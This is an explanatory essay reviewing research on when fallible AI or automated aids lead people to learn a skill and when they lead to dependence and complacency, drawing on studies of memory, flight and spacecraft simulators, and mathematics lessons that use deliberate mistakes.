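# When unreliable AI help leads to learning and when it produces dependence

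## What counts as learning, dependence and the ability to oversee

People usually do better work while they have an AI assistant. Some also become more skilled at the task, while others come to perform well only with the assistant. How often the assistant is wrong affects which of these happens, but the direction of the effect is not obvious. Someone who has seen a few mistakes may think harder about the next answer, or may simply have learned the wrong answers. This matters because hospitals, airlines and software companies rely on people to catch errors made by their automated systems.

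Two student nurses have to give a child a liquid medicine. The child weighs 18 kilograms, the prescription is 15 milligrams per kilogram, and the syrup contains 120 milligrams in every 5 millilitres. Both ask an AI assistant for the volume and get the right answer, 11.25 millilitres. One copies it onto the chart. The other does the calculation: 18 times 15 is 270 milligrams, the syrup contains 24 milligrams per millilitre, and 270 divided by 24 is 11.25. A month later, an examiner asks them to work out a dose for another child, with a different syrup and no assistant. Most people would expect the nurse who did the calculation to do better, but the examiner can't use the charts from the first day to predict who will pass, because they are identical.

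Assisted performance is how well a person does while the aid is available, and unaided performance is how well the same person does once it is gone. The main evidence of learning is a test of unaided performance after a delay. Dependence means that assisted performance holds up or rises while unaided performance falls or fails to develop. The nurse who did the sum also made a check, which here means a person's own attempt, successful or not, to test an output against the evidence.

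An experiment with the board game Othello produced results similar to the nurses' case. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), 111 adults played the end of a game with a chat assistant and then two more endgames alone. The researchers gave the assistant the best next move each time so that wrong advice would be rare. One participant only asked where to play, five times in 68 seconds, and narrowly won with 33 of the 64 discs, but then averaged 24 alone. Another proposed moves and explained them, and learned from the assistant's replies that diagonal captures count. This participant won with 41 discs and then averaged 36 alone, which tied for the best score in the study.

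Across the whole group, players with the assistant finished the assisted game with about 27 discs, against 22 for a comparison group without one. In the later solo games the difference shrank to a quarter of a disc, which could easily be chance. Players who won with the assistant's help were, if anything, less likely to do well alone. Of the 97 who finished every game, 29 won with help, and only 11 of those did well alone by the researchers' cutoff, while 45 of the 68 who lost with help did well alone. However, the researchers did not assign anyone to ask or to reason, so the players who reasoned aloud may just have been keener. The solo games also followed in the same sitting, so the effects over a month are unknown.

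### Why performance in practice misleads

Psychologists distinguished learning from performance long before chatbots existed. In *Learning Versus Performance*, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) describe performance as what an instructor can observe during practice or just after it, and note that it fluctuates. Learning is the relatively permanent change that lets someone retain a skill and use it in situations unlike the ones they practised. The two can move in opposite directions. In one experiment they review, people read a passage and then either reread it or tried to recall it without feedback. The rereaders remembered more after five minutes, but those who had tried to recall the passage remembered more after two days and after a week, even though they had recalled only about 70 per cent of it during practice.

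A study of joystick control is closer to working with an assistant. Another person physically guided some trainees through a tracking task, and these trainees did better than unguided ones during practice and on early tests. Six weeks later, the unguided trainees did better, and the guided trainees had retained no more than people who had only watched.

The psychologists Robert and Elizabeth Bjork explain such reversals by proposing that every memory has two strengths. Retrieval strength is how easily the memory comes to mind now, and it governs current performance. Storage strength is how well the memory is connected to everything else the person knows, and it slows forgetting. According to *Desirable Difficulties in Theory and Practice* (Bjork and Bjork, 2020), the higher a memory's retrieval strength at the moment of study, the less storage strength it gains. Some forgetting therefore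 helps, because the next retrieval then adds more storage strength. If the theory is right, keeping an answer on the screen while a person works is a poor way for them to learn it.

Some conditions that make practice harder or less accurate therefore improve later retention or transfer. Robert Bjork named them desirable difficulties. One is spacing, because material studied over several days is remembered better than material studied for the same hours in one sitting. Another is retrieval, as with the recalled passage. A third is generation, which means producing an answer instead of reading it. Bjork and Bjork warn in *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way* (2011) that anyone who looks up an answer they could have produced gives up a chance to learn. They also describe students who practised volume formulas for different solids, either mixed together or one solid at a time. A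 week later, the mixed group solved 63 per cent of new problems and the other group solved 20 per cent.

The theory has a limit that matters a good deal for AI errors. In an encyclopedia entry, *Desirable Difficulties Perspective on Learning*, Robert Bjork (2016) writes that many and perhaps most difficulties are not desirable. A difficulty helps only a learner who has the knowledge to overcome it. A student who does not know what "milligrams per kilogram" means gains little from attempting the calculation alone. An assistant's error makes the task harder only if the user notices it.

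Wrong answers can nonetheless be useful. Soderstrom and Bjork review experiments in which people saw a word such as "whale" and guessed the word paired with it, which experimenters had chosen so that nearly everyone would guess wrong. People who guessed and were immediately shown the right word ("mammal") remembered it better than those who had only studied the pair. An assistant's mistakes differ in that the learner doesn't make them and often no correction follows. Lessons built around deliberate mistakes are a closer comparison.

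Much of the research on AI in education measures students' performance rather than their learning. Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, criticise a meta-analysis of 69 studies that set out to examine student learning and reported a gain of about 0.7 standard deviations in "academic performance". Of the 51 studies behind that estimate, nine let students use ChatGPT during the test, nine clearly prohibited it, and 33 did not report whether they allowed it, according to jonjoncardoso (2026), in *The Wrong Test*. The large gain may therefore mostly reflect the quality of ChatGPT's answers. Asking users how well they did does not solve the problem. *The generative paradox* (2026) cites two studies of logical reasoning, with 698 participants in total, in which AI help raised accuracy but people still substantially overestimated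 their performance.

Even a proper unaided test needs something to compare it with. Writing about AI tools for fact-checking, Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, separates two quantities. The epistemic transfer effect concerns later performance on new cases without the tool:

$$\text{ETE}(c,k)=\mathbb{E}\,[\,Y(c)-Y(k)\,]$$

Here $Y$ is accuracy on the delayed test, $c$ is practice with the AI and $k$ is whatever the comparison group did instead. Tool-removal cost is the difference between people's current scores with and without the tool. If the student nurses score 95 per cent with the assistant and 70 per cent without it, the removal cost is 25 points, whether they would have scored 50 or 90 per cent had they never used it. A large removal cost may only mean that the tool is good. The choice of $k$ also matters, because a group that practised with AI can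 do worse than a group that practised alone and still know more than when it started.

### The operator who has to take over

Engineers found the same problem in people who were already skilled. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) considers the operators of industrial plants and, to a lesser extent, pilots. The designer automates whatever can be automated and leaves a person to watch the system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires manual skill, which deteriorates without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner. It also requires knowledge of how the plant behaves, which people build only by using that knowledge and seeing the results. Finally, the operator needs a sense of what the plant is doing at that moment, which manual operators used to get by arriving a quarter to half an hour before their shift. The operator also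 needs more skill than usual during a failure, because the plant is behaving abnormally.

Watching is no easier, and Bainbridge cites experiments which found that even highly motivated people can keep their visual attention for only about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Making operators keep a log does not help, because people can write numbers down without noticing what they are. And if the computer is there because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good basis for judging those decisions, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task." Bainbridge concludes that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may need the largest investment in training. The paper draws on scattered studies and does not estimate how fast skill disappears. Bainbridge also wonders how much operators will learn about a process from a display so clear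 that they need not think about it, which connects the paper with the Bjorks' work.

Bainbridge's argument covers two kinds of loss. Skill decay is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. Skill non-formation is the failure to acquire a skill because the aid did the work through which people learn it. Bainbridge anticipated both in 1983. Automated plants then relied on the skills of former manual operators, and later generations would not have those skills. Medical educators now use other names. Natali and colleagues (2025) write of "deskilling" and "upskilling inhibition", and UW School of Medicine and Public Health's *Questions on AI in education* (2026) pairs deskilling with "never-skilling". *AI as Teammate* (2026) points out that decay is easier to find because earlier assessments recorded the competence. Non-formation can be found only by comparison with people who trained differently,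 since there is no earlier score to compare with.

Automation bias occurs at the moment of use, when a person lets an aid's output replace their own look at the evidence. It leads to two kinds of mistake. The nurse makes an omission error if they miss a dangerous dose because the hospital's chart-screening software failed to flag it. They make a commission error if they follow the assistant when it gives the child's dose as 2.25 millilitres because it mistook the 120 milligrams for the content of each millilitre.

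Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its failure rate warrants, and so missing failures. Whether people are complacent depends on the system's reliability, the share of cases in which it is right, but how much they check depends on its perceived reliability, the share in which they believe it is right. Checking rarely is not complacent if the system rarely fails. If a check takes one minute and always works, the user spends 20 minutes checking per error found when the system errs once in 20 cases, and nearly 17 hours when it errs once in a thousand. Confident correctness is help that is nearly always right and comes without signs of doubt. Checking such help may not be worth the time in most cases, but a user who rarely checks gets hardly any practice at it.

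*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and found that both novices and experts became complacent, chiefly when other tasks competed for their attention. Simple practice did not eliminate complacency, and training and instructions did not prevent automation bias.

### Two hypotheses about errors

On one view, an assistant's errors benefit its users because noticing some of them leads users to trust the assistant less and check more. To check an answer properly, they must recall what they know and work through part of the problem themselves, which the Bjorks' research favours. An assistant that is never wrong would give them no such reason to check. Flight-simulator experiments on complacency provide evidence about the early steps of this argument, from failures to checking. The later steps are less certain, because users may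 only glance at an answer, and those who have lost faith in the assistant may stop consulting it. Bainbridge advised against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators attentive, because they would then not trust the system. The modern form of that proposal is the planted error, a mistake that someone deliberately puts into an aid's output for research, for teaching or to keep people alert.

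The opposing view is that errors do harm and accurate help teaches. A novice who cannot tell that 2.25 millilitres is wrong may learn to divide by the wrong number, which the medical educators call "mis-skilling". Checking also takes effort away from the task. Bainbridge reports a study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. Accurate help gives the learner sound examples and prompt correction. *AI to Learn 2.0* (2026) describes an experiment in which undergraduates who studied physics with an AI tutor built for particular lessons scored higher than classmates taught by active learning. The test came immediately afterwards, so the result is limited evidence of lasting knowledge.

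In the Othello study, accurate advice produced no reliable gain in unaided play on average, which counts against the view that good models are enough. Yet the player who learned about diagonals did so by making a mistake and getting an accurate correction, without any error by the assistant. Much of the disagreement is about whether people will think a problem through when nothing has gone wrong to prompt them. If a teacher or the task's design can get them to do so anyway, the case for a fallible assistant becomes much weaker.

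### Staying alert, acquiring a skill and catching an error

Arguments about fallible assistants often confuse three possible effects of errors. Errors might keep a person checking the AI's work, help them acquire the skill, or make them better at catching the AI's next mistake. Evidence for any one of these effects is weak evidence for the others. A novice can be suspicious of every dose and still be unable to say which is wrong, while the experts in Parasuraman and Manzey's review had the skill and failed to use it.

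The share of an AI's errors that a person catches is roughly the share of wrong outputs they check multiplied by the share of those checks in which they recognise the error. A reviewer who checks 90 per cent of wrong outputs and recognises the error in 30 per cent of those checks catches 27 per cent of the errors, the same as a reviewer who checks 30 per cent and recognises the error in 90 per cent of those checks. Planted errors might help the second reviewer, who seldom checks, but would do little for the first, who needs to learn the subject to recognise more errors.

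Oversight capacity is the ability to detect and correct an AI's errors, including when other tools are unavailable. The nurse who rejects 2.25 millilitres still has to work out the correct figure, 11.25. Oversight also requires recognising when the AI is right, because a nurse who rejected every answer would catch all of the assistant's errors but would reject its correct answers too.

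## Flight and spacecraft simulators: watching automation that sometimes fails

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested whether a machine's failures keep people alert. They gave volunteers three jobs at once on a simple computer flight simulator and had imperfect automation do one of them.

The 24 participants in the main experiment, none of them pilots, used a joystick to keep a target in the centre of one window. In another window, they pumped fuel between tanks to hold the two main tanks at a set level. Meanwhile, the automation monitored four engine gauges. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, a gauge drifted out of its normal range. Usually a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. When the automation failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice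 the gauge and press the right key. According to *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier report of the experiment, the researchers asked participants to concentrate on the joystick and fuel tasks. They also warned participants that the automation was not completely reliable and told them to catch any faults it missed.

For some participants, the automation's reliability never changed. It caught either 14 of the 16 faults in each ten-minute block (87.5 per cent) or nine of them (56.25 per cent). For the others, its reliability alternated between these two levels from one block to the next. Everyone worked for two hours, and the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes.

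People whose automation varied in reliability caught 82 per cent of its failures, compared with 33 per cent for people whose automation had constant reliability. Both groups had done well in practice when they monitored the gauges by hand, and they started the experiment at roughly the same level, but a large gap opened within about 20 minutes. The variable group did not catch more failures by neglecting the steering or the fuel. When the automation stopped working entirely, the constant group improved but still did not catch up.

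The number of failures people met doesn't seem to explain why the variable group was more alert. In the 100 minutes before the shutdown, the variable automation left 45 faults for each person to catch. The constant automation left 20 at its higher reliability level and 70 at its lower one, yet Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference in detection between people at those two levels.

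The researchers' explanation draws on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment, in which people form an attitude to a device when they first encounter it, and the attitude hardens each time the device behaves the same way. Automation that fails at a steady rate lets people settle on an opinion of it early, whereas automation that is good for ten minutes and poor for the next ten keeps them from doing so. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment compared detection rates, not what people believed. The simulator may also have contributed, because it reset the gauge after ten seconds if nobody noticed a fault, so a person could miss most of the automation's failures without finding out.

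### Why the other tasks mattered

In a second experiment, 16 people watched only the gauges. They caught nearly all the failures, whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. The participants in the first experiment could presumably have seen the failures too, but they were focused on something else.

It is harder to say whether they were complacent, because the researchers had told them to put the other two tasks first, and someone who divides their attention sensibly between three tasks will miss some faults. Human-machine systems researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that to judge complacency, one should compare what an operator looks at with what someone monitoring well would look at. The 1993 study measured only whether and how fast people responded.

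Later experiments by the same researchers ruled out some simple remedies. *Multi-Task Performance in Computer-Aided Systems* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2008), co-written by one of the original researchers, reviews these experiments. Pilots missed failures much as the non-pilots had. Moving the gauges to the centre of the screen did not help, which suggests that the problem was attention and not just where people were looking. Neither doubling the manual practice beforehand from 30 to 60 minutes nor giving people feedback on their performance helped.

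Doing the job by hand for a while did help people monitor the automation. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment by Mouloua, Parasuraman and Molloy in which the automation caught a constant 87.5 per cent of faults. Halfway through, some participants took over the gauges for ten minutes and then handed them back. Afterwards, they caught more of the automation's failures. This suggests that an assistant does not have to be made less reliable for people to regain their alertness, because they can do so by doing the work themselves.

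Automation that fails twice in ten minutes is much less reliable than most systems people would agree to use. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) therefore tested automation that failed only once in a half-hour session. People were more likely to miss the failure when they had other tasks, and when it came late in the session rather than early. A failure is hard to catch after a long run of correct performance, and such runs are usual with a good system.

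### How often the aid is wrong, and in what way

The 1993 finding that average reliability made no difference is much weaker than the finding about consistency, and it does not show that an aid's error rate is unimportant. The 24 participants were spread over four conditions, so each constant level had only about six people, too few to detect anything but a very large difference. Later experiments, including those by May, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) and by Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), gave conflicting results. Singh and colleagues also report that reliability significantly affected detection in one of their later studies.

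An aid's reliability certainly matters for how well people perform while using it. Wickens and Dixon, in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007), combined the results of earlier experiments with aids that detect or diagnose problems. The benefit fell steadily as reliability fell and disappeared at about 70 per cent, below which people did worse with the aid than without one. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), put the threshold at around 75 per cent and add that people may keep depending on an aid below it, even when they would do better to ignore it.

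The threshold is an average over particular laboratory tasks, so it should not be treated as a constant. An aid that is right 65 per cent of the time may help a person who would be right half the time alone, but it may not help an expert. The threshold still limits how much worse an assistant can be made to keep its users alert. If the assistant errs often enough, users would do better without it, and the evidence suggests that some will keep following it anyway.

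Two aids that are right equally often can still affect their users differently. Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots do a steering task while an alert warned them of other aircraft on a collision course. In one experiment, the basic version of the alert made ten false alarms and ten misses in 80 encounters. In another, it made 16 false alarms and four misses. It was right 75 per cent of the time in both.

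Researchers who study alarms distinguish compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which is assuming that all is well when it is silent. False alarms should mainly reduce compliance, and misses should mainly reduce reliance. As the alert gave more false alarms, the pilots complied less but steered better, presumably because they no longer had to keep checking the traffic display while the alert was silent. To predict what people will stop trusting and what they will be more careful about, we therefore need to know the type of error as well as the error rate.

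### Hearing about failures and meeting one

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey of the Berlin Institute of Technology asked whether it is enough to tell people that an aid may fail, or whether they have to see it fail. They recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who did not follow the instructions.

The students operated AutoCAMS, a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. The system keeps oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide and temperature within limits by itself until a fault occurs, such as a leaking valve or a broken sensor. An automated aid then raises an alarm, displays a diagnosis and lists what to do. The operator can check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs of the last four minutes. Each reading appears only when the operator clicks on it and disappears after ten seconds, so the researchers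 could see which evidence each person had looked up. Two small extra tasks kept the operator busy: recording a reading every minute and clicking on an icon whenever it appeared.

On the first day, the students learned to find and fix faults by hand. On the second day, they practised with the aid, and the researchers warned them all that it could fail and told them to cross-check it. For one group, the aid handled all ten practice faults correctly. For the other, it raised no alarm for two of the ten, and an experimenter went through the students' records with them to show them what they had missed. Everyone then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid diagnosed the first nine correctly, missed the tenth, diagnosed the next two correctly and missed the thirteenth. It raised an alarm for the last fault but gave the wrong diagnosis.

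At the first missed alarm, 80 per cent of the students who had only heard a warning made an omission error, meaning they did not respond before the system reached an extremely critical state. Among students who had experienced missed alarms in training, 18.2 per cent made this error. At the second missed alarm, the rates were 22.2 per cent for the first group and 18.2 per cent for the second.

The gap closed because the warned group improved. By the second miss, these students had experienced a missed alarm themselves, which apparently helped them in a way the warning had not. But the groups were tiny, and the 18.2 per cent is probably two people out of eleven. The second miss also came only three faults after the first, so the result gives little evidence of how long the lesson lasts.

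Meeting missed alarms in training made students more watchful only while the aid indicated that all was well. In the two minutes before a fault, students who had met missed alarms called up about 19 readings a minute, against 14 in the other group. Once the aid had raised an alarm and offered a diagnosis, both groups looked at about 60 per cent of the readings relevant to testing it. When the false diagnosis came, 74 per cent of all the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. By then both groups had met missed alarms, so the fairer comparison is how they checked the first nine diagnoses, and the groups were similar there too.

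Most of the students who followed the false diagnosis had not looked at everything they needed, but about a fifth had called up all the evidence against it. On the first nine faults, the students who followed it had checked an average of 49 per cent of the relevant readings, while those who later caught the error had checked 89 per cent.

In an earlier companion experiment, Manzey, Bahner and Hueper put false diagnoses into the training instead of missed alarms and found the opposite pattern. Bahner and colleagues report that students who had met false diagnoses later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only received a warning, but did not look at the system any more often while the aid was silent. In Berlin, distrust of one part of the system did not spread to other parts, although other researchers had found that it does. The Berlin researchers concluded that training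 should include failures of every function the operator will rely on.

The students' response was partly reasonable, because an aid that misses alarms may still be good at diagnosis, and distrusting everything it does would be wasteful. But people learn to guard against the failures they have already met. If the same is true in hospitals, a nurse whose screening software once missed a dangerous dose may read the charts more carefully and still accept the software's arithmetic. General-purpose AI assistants do so many different things that nobody could show a user every way they can fail.

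Wrong advice, which the missed alarms did not prepare people for, may also be the more harmful failure. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015), participants controlled a similar simulated process with an aid that worked perfectly for several trials and then, without warning, either disappeared or gave a wrong diagnosis. People became slower and somewhat less accurate when the aid disappeared, but their accuracy fell much further when it was wrong.

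When an answer is missing, people know they have to do the work, but a wrong answer looks like the right ones before it. Wickens and colleagues recommend that an aid show when it is less confident. That would give people a reason to check without adding any errors, provided the aid's confidence is low when it is wrong. An assistant that is usually right and always sounds confident gives people no such cue on the rare occasions when it fails.

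### The first failure and the second

People usually handle automation's first failure after a run of correct performance worse than later failures. Researchers call this the first-failure effect, and the Berlin group studied it in a larger experiment with 88 engineering students. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, again used AutoCAMS, with an aid that diagnosed faults and repaired them once the operator confirmed. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey's earlier account, *Misuse of automation* (2010), adds that the students first had to pass a 45-minute test without the aid.

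Every student's session ended with a false diagnosis. Half of the students had also received one at the start. Within each half, some had seen five correct diagnoses before the final false one and others had seen 20. The table shows how many students in each group of 22 followed the final false diagnosis.

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
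| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Overall, 20.4 per cent of those meeting their first failure made this commission error, against 4.5 per cent of those meeting their second. The difference was statistically significant, but it depends on only eleven people. The number of correct diagnoses beforehand had no significant effect, although the researchers had expected a longer run of them to make people more careless. Both students who made the error at a second failure had seen 20 correct diagnoses since the first. The protection may have been wearing off, but two people are too few to tell.

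Students who met an early failure also trusted the aid much less afterwards. Their trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they did not check less as it returned. Over the two hours, they looked at 97.4 per cent of the readings they needed to confirm the aid's correct diagnoses, against 92 per cent for students who had seen no failure. This is encouraging for anyone who wants people to keep checking an aid they have good reason to trust.

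Asking people about trust is a poor way to measure whether they check automation, because trust and actual dependence on automation are often only weakly correlated, according to slides from a talk at the National Academies. A survey in which users call themselves sceptical of an AI assistant is therefore poor evidence that they test its answers.

Even the difference in checking may not explain the difference in errors, since both groups looked at nearly everything. Of the eleven students who followed the final false diagnosis, six had skipped some of the evidence. The other five had called up every reading they needed, but four of them could not report those readings correctly when the researchers stopped the simulation and asked. Three of the four said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much lower than that. They had looked at the number and apparently seen what the diagnosis led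 them to expect. Only one student knew about the contradictory evidence and followed the aid anyway.

Manzey and colleagues had noticed the same thing in an earlier experiment with 56 students, reported in the same paper. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed its first false diagnosis, and 11 of those 18 had called up all the necessary readings. Students who caught the error slowed down when a reading contradicted the aid. Those who missed it spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right. Of the 14 students who worked on the same fault without an aid, 13 diagnosed it correctly.

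The researchers call this "looking but not seeing", and it makes counting checks an unreliable way to measure oversight. A reviewer who opens every file and scrolls to the bottom without reading leaves the same record as one who reads every file. An error in an aid's output may prompt people to go through the motions of checking without thinking.

Automation that does more of the work helps more when it is right and causes more trouble when it fails, according to the psychologist Christopher Wickens. His 2021 NASA talk, *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, is subtitled "The higher the tree, the harder it falls". The Berlin results fit this pattern only partly. In the experiment with 56 students, some aids only diagnosed the fault, some also listed the necessary actions, and some carried them out as well. Between 36 and 50 per cent of each group followed the false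 diagnosis, and the groups did not differ significantly. However, the level of help affected what operators could do afterwards.

### Alertness is not the same as skill

The study of the same 56 students comes closest in this research to measuring unaided performance. The students worked for five 40-minute blocks and had no aid in the first and last, so Manzey and colleagues could compare how well they managed alone before and after using one.

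The students diagnosed faults about as accurately as before and somewhat faster, probably because of practice. Students who had carried out the repairs themselves, with only the aid's diagnosis or advice, became considerably better between the first block and the last at keeping the oxygen level within its limits during a fault. Those whose aid had carried out the repairs did not improve at this and, if anything, got slightly worse.

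All the aids failed exactly once, so this result reflects how much work the aid did, not how often it was wrong. The students who missed out on practice were those who no longer had to act, and a few more false diagnoses probably would not have made up for that. The effect was small, and the last block came only a few hours after the first. Manzey and colleagues point out that such effects develop over months and years in real workplaces, so their experiment may understate them.

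Another experiment with a simulated process tested people after a delay, but it concerned how they checked the aid. In it, 45 people trained for three and a half hours with an aid that was either perfect, prone to missing faults or prone to misdiagnosing them. A week later, they worked for three hours with an aid that failed in both ways. Those who had trained with missed faults were very likely to follow a wrong diagnosis, as one would expect if people learn to guard only against the failures they have met. The groups had also come to trust the aid to different degrees, but these differences disappeared during the second session.

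The simulator studies therefore provide fairly good evidence that experiencing a failure makes people check more for that kind of failure, at least for a few hours. They do not test whether errors help people learn a skill. Before using the aid, the Berlin students had already learned to diagnose faults by hand, and those in the larger experiment had passed a test on it. When the aid failed, they could compare the readings with what they already knew, and if they ordered the wrong repair, the alarm stayed on until they found the right one. An early failure reminded them to use knowledge that a beginner would not have.

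## Mathematics lessons that use deliberate mistakes

A beginner has little knowledge to check a wrong answer against, so teachers who teach with mistakes usually tell students that the mistakes are there. They give students an erroneous example, which is a worked solution containing a mistake, and ask them to find, explain and correct it. Most of the research comes from school mathematics, and it includes some of the best evidence that other people's errors can help someone learn a skill.

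Suppose a pupil says that 0.25 is larger than 0.7 because 25 is larger than 7. The teacher tells a classmate that this is wrong and asks why. The reason is that the pupil has treated the digits after the decimal point as a whole number. The first digit shows tenths and the second shows hundredths, so 0.7 is seven tenths, or 70 hundredths, while 0.25 is only 25 hundredths.

Correcting the answer is easy, because there are only two numbers to choose from. But a classmate who just switches them may conclude that shorter decimals are larger, and go on to say that 0.4 is larger than 0.75. A good test detects both misconceptions. *Confrustion in Learning from Erroneous Examples* (Richey, McLaren and colleagues, 2019) gives the list 5.413, 5.75 and 5.6 as an example from the study's own test. Asked for the largest, a pupil who thinks longer decimals are larger will choose 5.413, and one who thinks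 shorter ones are larger will choose 5.6.

### Experiments with a decimal tutor

In *Using erroneous examples to improve mathematics learning with a web-based tutoring system*, Adams, McLaren and colleagues (2014) compared lessons that use deliberate mistakes with ordinary practice among 208 American pupils aged about 11 to 13. One group worked through 36 problems on a computer, 24 of which came with a wrong answer from a fictional pupil. In *Learning Math from Errors*, Sumeracki describes an exercise in which the fictional pupil continued the sequence 0.0, 0.4, 0.8 with 0.12 and 0.16. Pupils had to correct these to 1.2 and 1.6 and pick explanations of the mistake and the right answer from a list. The other group solved all 36 problems themselves and picked explanations for their solutions. The program gave both groups feedback.

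The two groups did about equally well on a test immediately afterwards. A week later, the pupils who had corrected mistakes scored 0.62 standard deviations higher, which would put their average pupil ahead of about 73 per cent of the other group. Both pupils who had started with little knowledge of decimals and those who had started with more benefited. The pupils who had corrected mistakes were also better at judging which of their own test answers were right, a skill closer to overseeing an AI than decimal arithmetic is. They liked the lesson less than the other group did.

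McLaren, Adams and Mayer (2015), in *Delayed Learning Effects with Erroneous Examples*, repeated the experiment with 390 pupils. Again the groups did not differ on the first test, but the pupils who had corrected mistakes were ahead a week later, this time by 0.33 standard deviations. Neither the first test nor the pupils' lesson preferences would have given a teacher a reason to use the mistakes.

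The comparison was not entirely fair, because in both experiments the pupils who corrected mistakes had to give more explanations and spent nearly twice as long on the lesson. In 2019, Richey and colleagues ran the lesson again with 174 pupils aged about 10 and 11. They removed one of the extra explanations and made the mathematical language more precise, rewording "longer decimals are larger" to refer to magnitude and digits to the right of the decimal point.

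This time there was no delayed benefit. Pupils who corrected mistakes scored 54 per cent before the lesson, 59 per cent just after it and 62 per cent a week later. Those who only solved problems scored 53, 62 and 63 per cent. Solving problems had a small advantage just after the lesson but none a week later, and the lesson with mistakes still took 11 minutes longer on average. Richey and colleagues suspect that pupils struggled with the new wording, but they had not yet tested that. If they are right, the benefit depends on explanations that the learner can follow, and rewording the lesson can remove it. The extra time may also account for part of the earlier results.

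*Confrustion and Gaming while Learning with Erroneous Examples in a Decimals Game* also found no benefit from a game version. Pupils watched a character make mistakes and then corrected them, but their later test scores did not differ significantly from those of pupils who played the games themselves.

Richey, Andres-Bray and colleagues (2019), in *More confusion and frustration, better learning*, searched the computer logs of the first two experiments for signs of confusion and frustration, such as repeated wrong attempts. They expected the mistakes to help pupils learn by confusing them. Pupils who worked with mistakes showed more confusion and frustration, but in both groups the pupils who showed the most tended to get the lowest scores. The researchers concluded that the pupils who worked with mistakes had learned more despite being confused. An AI assistant whose errors only confuse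 its users is therefore probably not teaching them much.

### What the learner already knows

In a 2007 study, Cornelia Große and Alexander Renkl gave learners worked solutions to probability problems. Some saw only correct solutions, while others saw a mixture of correct and incorrect ones. Learners who already knew a good deal did better with the mixture when they later faced unfamiliar kinds of problem. Those who knew less did worse with the mixture than with correct solutions alone. Highlighting the errors helped the novices significantly but made no difference to the advanced learners, who could presumably find the errors anyway.

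Their results fit the rule that a difficulty is desirable only for someone who can overcome it, but other researchers have found otherwise. Kelley Durkin and Bethany Rittle-Johnson gave pupils a good deal of guidance in comparing correct and incorrect decimal solutions, and the benefit did not depend on prior knowledge. Barbieri and Silla (2023), in *Evoking learning by examples through reducing misconceptions and highlighting procedures*, cite an earlier algebra study in which incorrect examples particularly helped pupils who knew little. These pupils are the most likely to hold the mistaken belief that an incorrect example shows.

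The amount of support may explain much of the disagreement. The decimal tutor told pupils that the answer was wrong, gave them possible explanations and did not let them continue until they had corrected it. A novice could manage that even if they could not find an error in an unmarked solution. Dieterich, Rumann and Rodemer (2025) came to a similar view after reviewing 40 studies in mathematics, medicine and science. According to UMPI's *Wrong answers, right learning*, a summary for teachers at the University of Maine at Presque Isle, they found that the benefits depended strongly on prompts and feedback, the complexity of the task and what learners already knew.

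### Learners' own mistakes

People can also learn from their own mistakes, as the experiments with word pairs showed. In 2009, Nate Kornell, Matthew Hays and Robert Bjork found the same benefit with questions nobody could answer, such as which peace treaty ended the fictional Calumet War. A failed attempt helped people remember the invented answer, even though trying could not bring them closer to it.

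In a 2001 study by Brady Butterfield and Janet Metcalfe, people answered general-knowledge questions, rated their confidence in each answer, and then saw the correct answers. On a later test, they were more likely to have corrected the errors they had made with high confidence than those they had made with low confidence. A common explanation is that people pay more attention to a correction that surprises them. In her 2017 review of this research, Metcalfe stresses that learners benefit from errors when corrective feedback follows. A user who has confidently accepted an AI assistant's wrong answer might also learn a lot, but only if someone corrects the error.

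Learners can even make the mistakes themselves, on purpose. UMPI's *Improve Learning* summarises an experiment by Qiang, Ma and Li (2025) in which some students invented plausible errors about the material they were studying and then corrected them. A week later, they scored 0.51 standard deviations higher than students who had written down what they remembered, and a full standard deviation higher than students who had restudied the material. The first comparison is a strong result because recalling material is already a good way to learn it.

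Zhang and Fiorella, in *An integrated model of learning from errors*, divide learning from one's own errors into two phases. In the first, learners call up related knowledge while producing a wrong answer. In the second, they detect and correct the error, comparing their answer with the right one and explaining the difference to themselves. Someone who reads an assistant's mistake skips the first phase, and also skips the second if they don't notice the mistake.

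In a teaching method that the education researcher Manu Kapur calls productive failure, pupils try to solve a problem that requires a concept they have not yet been taught. A teacher might ask which of two footballers scored more consistently over ten seasons, before the class has heard of standard deviation. Pupils may compare each footballer's best and worst seasons, or add up the changes from year to year, but they usually do not find the standard method. When the teacher then explains it, they already know what the method has to achieve and have seen where some alternatives fall short.

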